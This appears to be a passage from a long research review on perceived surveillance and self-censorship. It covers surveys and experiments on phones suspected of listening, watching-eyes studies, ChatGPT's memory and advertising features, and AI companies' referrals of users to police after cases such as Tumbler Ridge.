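*The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) examined whether people with a strong need to search or communicate online are less likely to hold back because of surveillance. It surveyed 898 people who had just taken part in the six-week experiment, so its sample is not independent of the experiment's. Respondents reported how often they noticed or thought about data collection, how strongly they needed to search, give opinions or reveal things about themselves online, and how far other people expected them to do so. They also rated how often the possibility of surveillance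 deterred them from each activity, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"). The averages were 2.44 for searching, 3.04 for expressing opinions and 3.19 for revealing personal information.

People who noticed surveillance more often also held back more often, but the associations were weak, between 0.09 and 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. People with a stronger need held back less overall, but Daoust-Braun and colleagues found no evidence that needs or social expectations weakened the link between noticing surveillance and holding back. Someone who badly needs an answer therefore seems about as sensitive to reminders of surveillance as someone who is merely curious.

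The survey is not precise enough to establish whether a stronger need to search changes the link between noticing surveillance and holding back. For searching, a score one point higher on noticing surveillance was associated with holding back 0.155 points more. The estimated effect of need on this link is close to zero, but its confidence interval extends to −0.12, and an effect that large would remove most of the link for each additional point of need. The estimate is imprecise mainly because respondents differed little in their need, with 87% reporting a strong need to search for information and fewer than 2% a weak one. The question was also about searching in general, so the answers may not reflect the need of a person who rarely has to search but is desperate to on the day she fears she has an infection.

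The survey also partly tests Büchi and colleagues' proposal that people who notice surveillance hold back because they come to expect bad consequences. For searching, these expectations accounted for about 15% of the association between noticing surveillance and holding back. For opinions and personal information, Daoust-Braun and colleagues found no significant contribution. All the answers come from a single questionnaire, so it is also possible that people hold back first and then justify it by expecting trouble.

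### The nearest tests with AI assistants

None of these experiments used an AI assistant. The Swiss participants read news and answered questions about browsers and online services, and Strycharz and Segijn asked about televisions and phones. There is reason to expect assistants to matter at least as much. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents regarded chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, and they ranked it above the contents of emails. However, this measures their concern, not their behavior.

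Some users do censor what they type to an assistant when they think a particular person might read it. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) describes people who share one AI account with friends, siblings or strangers. Some avoided certain topics or wrote more formally because the others could see the chats. Some opened separate free accounts for sensitive questions, so they still got their answers. They feared embarrassment in front of the people who shared their account, which is different from fearing that a company is profiling them.

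*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Google DeepMind that is the closest thing to an experiment on assistants that profile their users. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot used information from earlier conversations. Another group's chatbot used participants' answers to a long personal questionnaire, which the researchers had presented as an eligibility check before the trial. The control group's chatbot had no information about its users.

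Participants rated both informed chatbots as clearly more personalized. Those who used them reported confiding as much as the control group, felt just as comfortable asking a chatbot for advice, and found the chatbot no creepier. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster from day to day in the memory group than in the control group, although the average difference over the five days fell just short of statistical significance.

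This is evidence that an assistant doesn't silence people as soon as it shows that it has information about them. But Akbulut and colleagues varied the information the chatbot had, not what participants believed about surveillance. Everyone, including the control group, had given the researchers personal information and was being paid to talk about their relationships, so even people using a neutral chatbot had little reason to think they were unobserved. The topics, such as setting boundaries and repairing a friendship, were also less risky than a question about abortion in a state that bans it.

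The trial could also have missed an effect as small as the Swiss one. Akbulut and colleagues chose a sample size to detect differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations. In the Swiss experiment, comfort with sharing opinions fell by about 0.17, measured in a similar way.

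## When nobody is watching: listening phones, staged threats and painted eyes

The Swiss experiment could not show how a false belief in surveillance affects people, because everyone in it really does live with data collection. Research on phones that supposedly listen to their owners comes closer, as do a 1970s experiment in which psychologists threatened people with the FBI and a long series of experiments with pictures of eyes.

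### The belief that phones listen

Many people have talked about a product and then seen an advertisement for it on their phone. In spring 2023, Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues asked 886 smartphone users in three countries how this could happen (*My phone must be listening!*, 2025). In the United States, 72% thought it at least somewhat likely that a device had listened to the conversation, compared with 57.1% in Poland and 55.8% in the Netherlands.

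Most of these people also had other explanations. In all three countries, respondents on average thought their own earlier searches and shopping were more likely than listening to be the cause. Before suggesting any explanations, the researchers asked people who had noticed such an advertisement for their own, and 47% of the Americans, 28% of the Poles and 20% of the Dutch brought up listening. These figures are probably too low, because many others told a story that hinted at listening without mentioning it. Still, for many people the belief seems to be a suspicion rather than a firm conviction.

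People inclined to believe conspiracy theories suspected listening more often, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.38. Being good with technology made no significant difference.

### Thousands of apps and no audio

Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Panoptispy*, tested whether Android apps send out recordings of their users. They collected 17,260 apps and found that about 44% asked for permission to use the microphone. Because a permission request shows only what an app might do, the researchers ran 9,100 of the apps on real phones, with a program tapping and swiping at random for up to 16 minutes per app. They captured the data leaving the phones, searched it for sound, pictures and video, and found no app that sent audio.

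The researchers did find 12 cases in which an app leaked images or video. GoPuff, a delivery app, started recording its own screen as soon as the user opened it and sent the video to an analytics company. One recording included the user's postcode. Android required no permission for this, and the app gave no notice. A user who suspected GoPuff of secretly recording her would have been right, although it recorded her activity in the app and not her speech.

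The audit can't rule out listening altogether. Pan and colleagues did not examine what apps do in the background, where secret listening would be most useful, and they tested no iPhones. They would also have missed an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only the text. Two voice assistants they examined, Hound and Robin, worked this way.

That gap also weakens a popular argument against the belief. Muir, in *No, your phone isn’t listening to you*, points out that streaming audio all day would use about 5 gigabytes a month, which anyone analysing the phone's traffic would notice. But a person who speaks 15,000 words a day produces less than 3 megabytes of text a month, which would be much easier to overlook. Transcribing speech all day would probably drain the battery, though, which would be a different sign of listening.

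The audit therefore suggests that secret listening by ordinary apps is unlikely but not impossible. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, still called the worry "probably a rational fear" on The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 9.15.18* (2018). He reasoned that phones have microphones that apps can use, and that companies already collect a lot of other data from phones.

### How an advertisement can match a conversation

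Chance alone will produce some matches. Suppose someone sees 100 advertisements a day, and one in 10,000 happens to concern something she has just talked about. She will see three or four matches a year, and she won't remember the 36,000 or so advertisements that matched nothing. Three or four a year is close to the average reported by the American respondents who had noticed such advertisements.

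Ordinary tracking makes an advertisement more likely to match a recent conversation, because people talk about things that interest them and advertisers infer those interests from searches and purchases. A person may search for tennis rackets, forget about it, mention rackets to a friend a week later and then see an advertisement based on the search. Segijn and colleagues add that the conversation can make her notice an advertisement she would otherwise have scrolled past.

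The belief that phones listen is therefore only partly false. The woman with the rackets is wrong about how the advertiser learned of her interest, but right that somebody has been tracking it. The false part matters because it makes her cautious about what she says aloud. If she knew that only her searches were tracked, she might search less, but she would have no reason to leave her phone in another room before talking to her doctor.

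### Why a flat denial is too simple

Voice assistants have given people some grounds for suspicion. According to NordVPN's *Is my phone listening to me?*, Apple agreed in early 2025 to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over Siri recordings but denied sharing voice data with advertisers. The Hans India's *Privacy Fears Rise as Two in Three Indians Report Ads* reports that Google agreed to pay $68 million over claims that its assistant had eavesdropped on users and passed private conversations to advertisers. Companies often settle to avoid a trial, so neither payment proves that advertisers received anyone's conversations. But assistants sometimes switch on by accident, and human reviewers have listened to some of the resulting recordings.

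Companies also use what people deliberately say to a smart speaker. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022) compared the advertisements shown to invented users with different habits. It found that Amazon and outside companies, including advertising services, collected data on how people used Echo speakers, and that as many as 41 advertisers matched their tracking records with Amazon's. Asking a speaker a question is different from talking near it, but the distinction may seem small to a user who gets a related advertisement.

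One company advertised the listening that people feared. Cox Media Group, an American media and marketing firm, offered small businesses a service called "Active Listening", which it said could target advertisements using conversations picked up by smart devices. In May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that the service used no voice data and that Cox and two partners had been reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The three firms agreed to pay $930,000. The FTC added that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting the recordings without proper consent would also have broken the law.

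Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the case, suspects that the sales team invented an impressive name for ordinary ad targeting and then took the metaphor too far. Cox's pitch gave the public good evidence for a false belief, so Cox shares responsibility for that belief whatever its motive. The settlement money goes to the businesses that bought the service, not to people who stopped talking near their phones because of the pitch.

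### A tape for the FBI

In 1975 the psychologists Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo created a fear of surveillance by asking people for their opinions on marijuana and telling some of them that a videotape would go to the FBI. They varied the taping separately from this threat, so some people were threatened but not taped, some were taped but not threatened, and others experienced both or neither.

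The people who were threatened but not taped are the most informative about perceived surveillance. If they still expected the FBI to see them when they spoke, anything they held back was due to that expectation, since no one was taping them. Comparing them with people who were neither threatened nor taped shows the effect of the threat alone, and comparing them with people who were both threatened and taped shows what real recording adds.

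Psychological theory offered two opposite predictions. People who feel singled out may avoid giving opinions to blend back into the crowd. But people who feel their freedom is threatened may assert it by speaking more boldly or attacking whoever made the threat. This response, called reactance, would produce the "warming effect" that Festic and colleagues later described in a minority of their Swiss participants.

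White and Zimbardo concluded that surveillance inhibits speech and makes people respect the government less. They argued that if people are inhibited, the First Amendment has "at least been psychologically breached" (quoted in Hacking with Care's *The “chilling effects” of surveillance on freedom of speech*, 2014). Three years earlier, in *Laird v. Tatum*, the Supreme Court had refused to treat that kind of inhibition as an injury.

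The experiment offers some evidence that a threat of surveillance can silence people, but weaker evidence that everyday suspicion does. The FBI is much more frightening than an advertiser. Marijuana was illegal, so a favourable opinion could look like a confession. Participants were told exactly who would watch the tape, whereas someone who wonders about her phone has only a vague idea of who might be listening and why. It was also a single experiment, done half a century ago.

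### Eyes on the wall

Pictures of eyes are a much weaker stimulus, because nobody believes a poster can see. In 2006 Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts reported an experiment in a university coffee room where people paid for drinks by putting money in an honesty box. Each week the researchers changed the picture above the price list, alternating between eyes and flowers. People paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes.

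The result inspired many similar experiments, most of which tested whether eyes make people more generous. Northover and colleagues pooled their results in two meta-analyses. According to the British Psychological Society, the first covered 26 experiments with 2,700 participants and measured how much people gave. The second covered 27 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants and measured whether they gave anything. The effect sizes were 0.03 and 0.13, where zero means no effect, and the researchers concluded that the eyes had not made people more generous.

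A later meta-analysis, Dear, Dutton and Fox's *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*, reached a more positive result. It pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%. If 20 people in 100 would normally drop litter, a reduction of that size would leave 13.

Both findings could be right, because people may care more about not being caught breaking a rule than about being seen to be generous. The coffee room fits this explanation, since taking a drink without paying is closer to petty theft than to a lack of generosity. Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, also points out that the generosity meta-analysis left out the coffee study by design. Nettle accepts that the effect is fragile in laboratory games about money, but thinks it may be real in some everyday settings and that only experiments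 in similar settings can show whether it is.

The true reduction could be well below 35%, because the 15 experiments on antisocial behaviour averaged only about 136 participants each, and small studies are more likely to be published if their results are striking.

Even a reliable 35% would not be a chilling effect, because nobody gives up anything legitimate by not stealing coffee. But if a picture of eyes can affect people who know it can't see them, feeling watched doesn't always depend on a considered belief about who is watching. The feeling may simply remind people of what others approve of. The pressure to conform that Penney (2022) emphasizes could then stop someone from asking an embarrassing but lawful question, just as it stops her from littering. None of the three meta-analyses tested this, since they covered only giving and misbehaviour.

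### Taking the conversation elsewhere

Some young people say they hold back lawful speech because they think a device may be listening. In *Convenience vs. Control* (Campbell, De Clark and colleagues, 2026), 26 Canadians aged 16 to 24 discussed voice assistants in five focus groups. One said of medical conversations with their parents, "I don't like to do it around my phone." Another reported seeing rackets all over Facebook's marketplace about an hour after a conversation. The researchers did not check whether any device had been listening, and treated these accounts as beliefs that affect behaviour whether or not they are true.

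The participant with the medical worries still talks to their parents, just not near the phone. This is a small inconvenience if the family can easily talk somewhere else. Others gave up more. One unplugged their smart speaker, and another had disconnected the phone's internal microphone and used a Bluetooth device for calls. A third preferred typing to being "recorded all the time". But one participant didn't care how companies used their data, and another felt that devices would listen "no matter what".

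These accounts show that suspicion can change where people talk and which devices they use, even without proof that anyone is listening. They don't show how common this is, because the groups were small and the researchers recruited partly through schools, universities and personal contacts. Segijn and colleagues surveyed far more people but asked what they believed, not whether they had stopped saying anything. A false belief can plausibly silence people, especially when they fear serious consequences, but nobody has shown that the widespread belief in listening phones often does.

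Such a belief can also be hard to correct. One participant in Campbell and colleagues' groups owned an Alexa speaker with a mute button but wasn't certain the button worked. Even if the button does cut off the microphone, the owner has no way to tell and may go on talking as if it were on.

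## ChatGPT's memory and what users make of it

Users who suspect ChatGPT of keeping notes on them are probably right if they have left its memory on, whereas people who suspect their phones of secretly recording their conversations are probably wrong. ChatGPT users can read some of the notes. They are more likely to be mistaken about how ChatGPT makes the notes, what other information it uses and where the notes go.

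### From a list of notes to a running summary

A language model retains nothing from one chat to the next. Its answers depend on its training and its context, which is the text the software gives it, including the current conversation. An assistant can therefore remember a user only if the software saves part of one conversation and adds it to the context of a later one.

ChatGPT's first memory feature, which OpenAI announced in February 2024, kept a list of notes about the user. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's history of the feature, the model saved a note when a chat contained a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a July trip to Singapore. In the user records examined in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, the model sent a sentence about the user to a tool called "bio" while answering, and the tool stored it for later chats. These notes went out of date, so a user who had come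 home from Singapore could still get restaurant tips for Singapore.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through many past chats and writes an account of the user without waiting for a cue. A more capable version began to replace the list in June 2026, first for paying users in the United States. It also revises its account, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Factual recall on OpenAI's own tests rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

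Software can give the model stored material about a user by placing a short summary at the start of every chat, or by searching past material and inserting only the passages that fit the current question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Pasting in the whole history works badly because models lose track of details in very long texts, as Zhang and colleagues note in their review of earlier research. OpenAI doesn't give its exact method, but its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* suggests that ChatGPT combines the two. ChatGPT keeps updating a broad summary and looks for further details when they are likely to improve an answer. Depending on the user's plan and region, it can draw on past chats, saved notes, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

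The user sees less than this. She can read a summary of her memory and, under some answers, a list of sources, but OpenAI warns that both may be incomplete. She may learn more about the profile from the answers. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and ChatGPT advises against food halls on the first night "because you dislike cramped solo seating". It adds that the user's need for air conditioning is "unusually strict". OpenAI presents this as good service, and many users will agree, but such an answer could also be the kind of cue that sets off a chilling effect.

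Other assistants have similar memory features. Google turned on Gemini's memory of past chats by default. If a user connects other services, Gemini can also draw on her photos, YouTube history and saved data from Search and Maps, according to Google. She can also import the profile a rival assistant has built of her, according to Google's *Make the switch*. Anthropic's Claude gained memory for all users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University. Anthropic says that Claude keeps a running summary and that its searches of a user's old chats appear in the conversation. Claude also has a separate setting for sensitive topics and never saves government ID numbers, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*.

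Meta advertised its AI app in 2025 as "built to get to know you". Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, collects this and similar slogans, including a claim by the head of Microsoft AI that its assistant remembers "who you are". A user of Muse, the agent Meta launched in 2026, can't learn from these slogans what it keeps. Gaertner objects that knowing someone sounds like something a friend does, but friends forget things and check whether they have understood. A company that uses such slogans is also telling people that it is building a picture of them, in the hope that they will like the idea.

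### What 2,050 saved notes contain

*Self-Portrait* draws on ChatGPT data donated by 80 users recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. The users requested their data under EU law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. All had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. The data from 65 users included saved notes, 2,050 in total, or an average of about 32 each.

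Only 84 of the notes, or 4%, followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember", "save" or "add to memory". The researchers class the other 96% as notes that ChatGPT created without being asked. The true share of unrequested notes is probably a little lower, since a keyword search misses requests in other words. The search may also have missed requests in other languages, because the researchers' examples are all English and most participants lived in continental Europe. But even if it missed three requests for every one it found, users would have asked for only 16% of the notes.

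Many users would not expect ChatGPT to save details about them without being asked. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". The company's main help page is more accurate, adding that ChatGPT may save useful context by itself.

The study classed 28% of the notes as containing personal data under EU law, most often names or details of a person's economic, social or cultural identity. It classed 7% as containing information that the law protects more strictly, mainly about health, even though OpenAI's stated policy was not to save such details unless the user asked. These percentages are rough because an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, did the labelling, and it agreed with the researchers only 74% of the time in a check of 100 notes. When a label is uncommon, two raters can agree that often mostly because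 neither applies it.

Health details appeared in the notes of 35% of participants. This almost certainly means 35% of the 65 who had notes, or about 23 people. A German news report applied the figure to all 80 participants, but the study also found personal data for 91% of participants, and 91% of 80 would be 73 people, more than had notes.

Psychological insights appear in 52% of the notes, but most are less intimate than the term suggests. The researchers looked for seven kinds of mental state, including desires, which cover any preference or goal. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological notes and emotions in only 14%, or about 7% of all notes. A preference for work-life balance would count as much as one user's recorded fear of failure in career decisions. Still, some notes are very personal, such as one recording that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family.

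The researchers also found that, on average, 84% of the words in a note appeared somewhere in the user's history. They report this as 84% of the notes being "directly grounded" in what users said, but word overlap doesn't quite show that. A long history contains most ordinary words, and it also included ChatGPT's earlier notes, so each note was partly compared with ChatGPT's own writing. When the researchers used only the message that triggered the note, the overlap fell to 47%.

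A second test is more informative, though it also counted earlier notes as evidence. GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from what the user had said. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% came from uploaded files that GPT-4o had not seen. If all of it were wrong, a typical user with notes would have about three false ones. However, a user may mind a correct note about her loneliness more than a wrong one about her taste in music.

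Unlike a survey, donated chat records show what ChatGPT saved to memory and which message prompted it. But they don't show how a saved memory changed later answers, whether the user knew about it, or what questions people decided not to type. People who give researchers their chat history are also presumably less worried about being watched than most.

The notes are only a small part of what a newer memory system could use, because a process that reads past chats in the background can also draw on messages from which ChatGPT saved nothing. Participants sent 22,971 messages in the conversations that produced the notes, and ChatGPT saved something from about one in eleven. GPT-4o found personal details in about 12,800 of the others.

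The researchers also trained models to reword questions to reveal less about the person asking. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. By their measure, over 94% of the reworded questions no longer tied the sensitive detail to the user. The user with the syphilis question could likewise ask how soon the test becomes reliable, without mentioning her encounter. She would get her answer, though it might be less tailored, and a system could still infer why she asked.

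### How users picture memory

Few users can describe how ChatGPT's memory works. When Zhang and colleagues asked their 18 interviewees, some said it lasted only as long as one chat. Others thought the company trained the model on their conversations. One imagined the assistant extracting important points and keeping them in a separate "memory", which is a good description of the saved list. Several admitted they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

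The errors can lead users to share too much or ask too little. Someone who thinks that memory ends with the chat may confide things she would otherwise leave out. This was true of ChatGPT until 2024, so she may not have noticed the change. Someone who thinks that memory is a form of training may hold back questions for fear that her secrets will turn up in a stranger's answers. Saving a note about her does not alter the model, but her fear has some basis, because OpenAI may also use chats and remembered details from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user has turned that setting off.

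In *Hoovered up as a data point*, a British survey, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues questioned 211 people who used a chatbot at least once a month. They avoided mentioning privacy when recruiting participants. Only 7% had opted out of having their chats used for training. Many wrongly believed that deleting data or opting out would remove what a model had already learned. There is no practical way yet to remove one person's chats from a large trained model.

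The same respondents were generally reluctant to share sensitive information, and some worried that a system would draw conclusions about them without their knowledge. So a person can be both too cautious and too trusting. She might leave her name out of a chat, although ChatGPT can get it from her account, but describe her symptoms in detail because she plans to delete the conversation. The survey asked about training and deletion, not memory, so it doesn't measure how many people misunderstand the notes.

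### Some users quit and others confide more

Users of romantic companion chatbots give some of the most vivid accounts of pulling back. For *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, Azam, Karim and Das (2026) collected 2,909 posts from 79 Reddit communities over the year to November 2025. They found that users tended to merge training, moderation and profiling into a general sense that someone was watching. One wrote that stored memories were like "surveillance in my home when I am talking to my friends". Another was alarmed when a bot guessed that they lived in Germany.

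A third user discovered that a companion had saved details about their social anxiety and a traumatic experience. The user suggested that it stop adding memories, then that it delete everything, and finally deleted the account. Deleting an account is a stronger reaction than withholding a question, but this user had already confided in the companion.

Azam and colleagues found the posts by searching for words such as "privacy", "tracking" and "delete account", so the posts can't be used to estimate how common such reactions are. Many of the complaints were about having to upload an identity document, which people can sensibly refuse to do even if they don't feel watched. Also, people who respond by typing less are unlikely to post about it.

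*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) reports contrasting findings from interviews with 21 Americans about how they behaved with chatbots that seemed empathetic. Almost all said that they shared more, including details of grief and trauma, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. They felt encouraged to share because the chatbot seemed to understand their situation and replied without judging, although they did not believe it cared about them. One said that talking to a computer program spared them the embarrassment of telling a person.

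Memory contributed to this feeling. A participant who had lost their father talked to a chatbot about it for months and felt understood when it recalled what they had told it. But the companion user with the traumatic experience found it unbearable when a chatbot remembered something painful.

These findings are compatible, partly because the studies sampled people at opposite extremes. One group had written about privacy, and the other included only people who had felt empathy from a chatbot. The same person could also belong to both groups at different times. She might confide in a chatbot for months because nobody seems to be there, then see a saved note or a new policy and remember that a company is involved. What people disclose also depends on the topic, since someone who talks freely about grief may still not ask about abortion.

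Averages can hide such differences. Suppose ten people each bring ten personal matters to an assistant, and the company then adds memory. Eight of them like it and bring two more matters each, while the other two become uneasy and bring three fewer each. The total rises from 100 to 110, so a study of averages would find that memory makes people confide more, even though two people no longer get some of the answers they wanted. In Google DeepMind's five-day trial, a chatbot with memory did not make people confide less on average, but that doesn't rule out that some of them did.

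It is also a problem when people confide more because they misjudge the risk. A few of Cao and colleagues' participants assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would protect their data better, but a chatbot's kind tone is no evidence of how the company stores its records. A person who describes her marriage in detail on that assumption might have said less if she had known that a leak or a court order could expose the conversation.

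A company that tried only to make its users less afraid would therefore do some of them a disservice. It would be better for their fear to match the facts. The user with the syphilis question could then ask it but leave out the name of the person she had slept with.

### Whether a machine counts as an observer

If people confide in a program because it isn't a person, they may not mind a program watching them. Experiments can test how people react to being watched by a machine, though they can't settle the dispute between Posner and Calo over whether a machine alone can cause privacy harm.

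Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, ran four experiments. In one, 117 people, mostly students, thought up ideas for a theme park during a video call while either a research assistant or an AI supposedly monitored them. After three minutes, everyone got a message that they weren't producing enough ideas. Those who thought an AI was watching felt less free, rating their autonomy 3.91 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.61 in the other group. In the next task, which they did alone, they came up with 6.2 ideas on average, compared with 7.7 in the other group. The "AI Technology Feed" in the call was an account the researchers had created, so participants were reacting to their beliefs about it.

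An earlier experiment with 157 students had similar results: 31% of those monitored by AI criticized the surveillance, compared with 7% of those monitored by a human. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people expect an algorithm to misread them because they think it can't consider their circumstances. They cite a student who kept as still as "a mannequin" during exams, fearing that monitoring software would mistake movement for cheating. This resembles a chilling effect, since the student gave up innocent behaviour because of how a machine might classify it.

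Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, had found the opposite. In five experiments on tracking at work, people accepted monitoring more readily when only technology was involved. They worried less about negative judgment and therefore expected to feel freer.

Schlund and Zitek think the purpose of the monitoring could explain the difference. In their last experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where either a person or an algorithm analysed some of their calls. They expected less autonomy under the algorithm than under the person when the aim was to evaluate them (2.49 against 2.85), but not when the aim was to give them feedback for their own development. This can't be the whole explanation, because Raveendhran and Fast also varied the stated purpose, and people still preferred the technology.

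Users may have two different fears about being judged. A human observer can think badly of them, which is embarrassing even if nothing follows. An algorithm is less likely to embarrass them, but it may misjudge them in a way that has consequences, and they may doubt that they could explain themselves. An assistant would then remove the first fear and leave the second. This fits the participant who felt less embarrassed with a program. It also fits a user who keeps a question about abortion from an assistant because she worries about what could happen if it, or someone with access to its records, draws a conclusion from the question.

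None of these experiments used a chatbot that people had chosen to talk to, and Schlund and Zitek had no unmonitored group. The experiments show that a machine can affect people at least as much as a human observer, but not how much a machine makes them hold back compared with no observer. Most people use assistants for help, which is closer to feedback than to evaluation, but ChatGPT also evaluates them in some respects. OpenAI estimates whether users are under 18 from signals such as when they use the product and what they talk about. It also still uses context for some safety purposes when a user has switched memory off.

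### Advertisements below the answers

On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It then announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by August it had launched them in five more countries, including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The ads are labeled and appear below answers. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads do not influence the answers, and advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks, and never anyone's chats or memories.

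ChatGPT chooses advertisements partly by the topic of the current chat. If a user has personalized advertising turned on, it can also use their past chats and memory. OpenAI did not initially offer this personalization in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

Advertisements in ChatGPT can now echo something a person typed earlier, which gives users a new reason to believe that the assistant is watching them. When memory served only to improve answers, users could assume that OpenAI kept notes for their benefit. Now that the notes can also help the company earn money from their attention, users can reasonably suspect that it keeps notes partly for that reason.

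A ChatGPT user who thinks last month's conversation led to today's advertisement may be right, whereas the belief that phones listen was mostly false. By OpenAI's account, though, the advertiser has not read the conversation. The advertisement could also be based on the current chat alone, such as one for meal kits that appears under a recipe. But if a company advertises only in chats about debt, for example, it can guess something about everyone who clicks through to its website, without seeing what they typed. OpenAI says it is building safeguards against narrow targeting, which would reduce this risk.

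In March 2026 OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from the early test but did not explain what it had measured. Average trust could also hold steady while some people stop asking certain questions, and the figures may omit people who leave altogether.

OpenAI keeps advertisements out of conversations about personal health, mental health and politics, the subjects people have most reason to hold back on. This should spare the user with the syphilis question an embarrassing advertisement for home testing kits. But the system has to detect that she is asking about her health in order to withhold the advertisement.

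## When AI companies report users to the police

OpenAI's software also scans what people type to ChatGPT for signs of violence, and the company passes some of what it finds to the police. Anthropic does the same with Claude. Few users will ever be reported, but a police visit is a far more frightening consequence of being observed than an unwelcome advertisement. Much of the debate about such reports concerns a case that OpenAI decided not to report.

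### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and wounded many others before dying of a self-inflicted wound. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, an automated review had flagged messages that referred to gun violence, and employees had discussed whether to alert the Canadian police but decided against it. OpenAI's rule was to report a user only if its reviewers found "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

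On February 26, OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, in a letter that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in the account (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so it can now report a user who has not mentioned a target, a means or a time for the violence, and that it would report the account if it discovered it today. OpenAI had a system meant to catch banned users who return, but the company learned that the shooter had a second account only after the shooter's name became public.

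The letter says that OpenAI began revising its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". The letter was written 16 days after the shooting, so the revision probably began before the shooting, but OpenAI had not rechecked the accounts it had already banned. *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later offered to review previously flagged accounts. At the time of BetaKit's report, OpenAI had not shown the chats to the public or the Canadian government. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the fault in 2025 lay in the rule or in how employees applied it.

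### From an automated flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes how a chat can reach the police. Software first scans what users write and how they behave, using blocklists, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and AI models that reason about the content. When it flags a conversation or an account, a trained employee reads the flagged messages in context and may look at the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A smaller number of cases are investigated more deeply using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

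This version doesn't include the words "serious physical", which were in the rule BetaKit reported in February. It may only be a looser summary of the same rule, but users have no way to find out what the threshold for reporting is.

OpenAI treats people who may harm themselves differently from those who may harm others. ChatGPT directs them to crisis lines and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may also alert the parent. According to *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, OpenAI does not report self-harm to the police. This policy is harder to apply when someone threatens to kill both another person and themselves.

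Anthropic has published less about its process. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that the company's privacy policy, in force since September 10, 2026, lets it share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. The wording covers property and doesn't require imminent harm, so it allows more than OpenAI's stated rule does. Brinsa (2026) complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic's policies specify what it may do, but not who decides, how quickly or at what threshold.

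### What the reported cases look like

One of OpenAI's referrals shows why a company might want to report a user. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and his messages soon turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), OpenAI told the FBI, which gave the local sheriff two months of the man's chats. Officers checked on the woman and found that he had been harassing her with calls and messages from a series of phone numbers. She had ended the relationship by phone because she feared his reaction. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation.

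In a less clear case, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, and held him for 54 days. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over his questions but not ChatGPT's replies. The Florida file also contained only the user's side of the conversation. Investigators should see both sides, because a threat may read differently if the assistant suggested a violent story or kept asking for more detail.

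News outlets reported three referrals by Anthropic between September and early December 2026.

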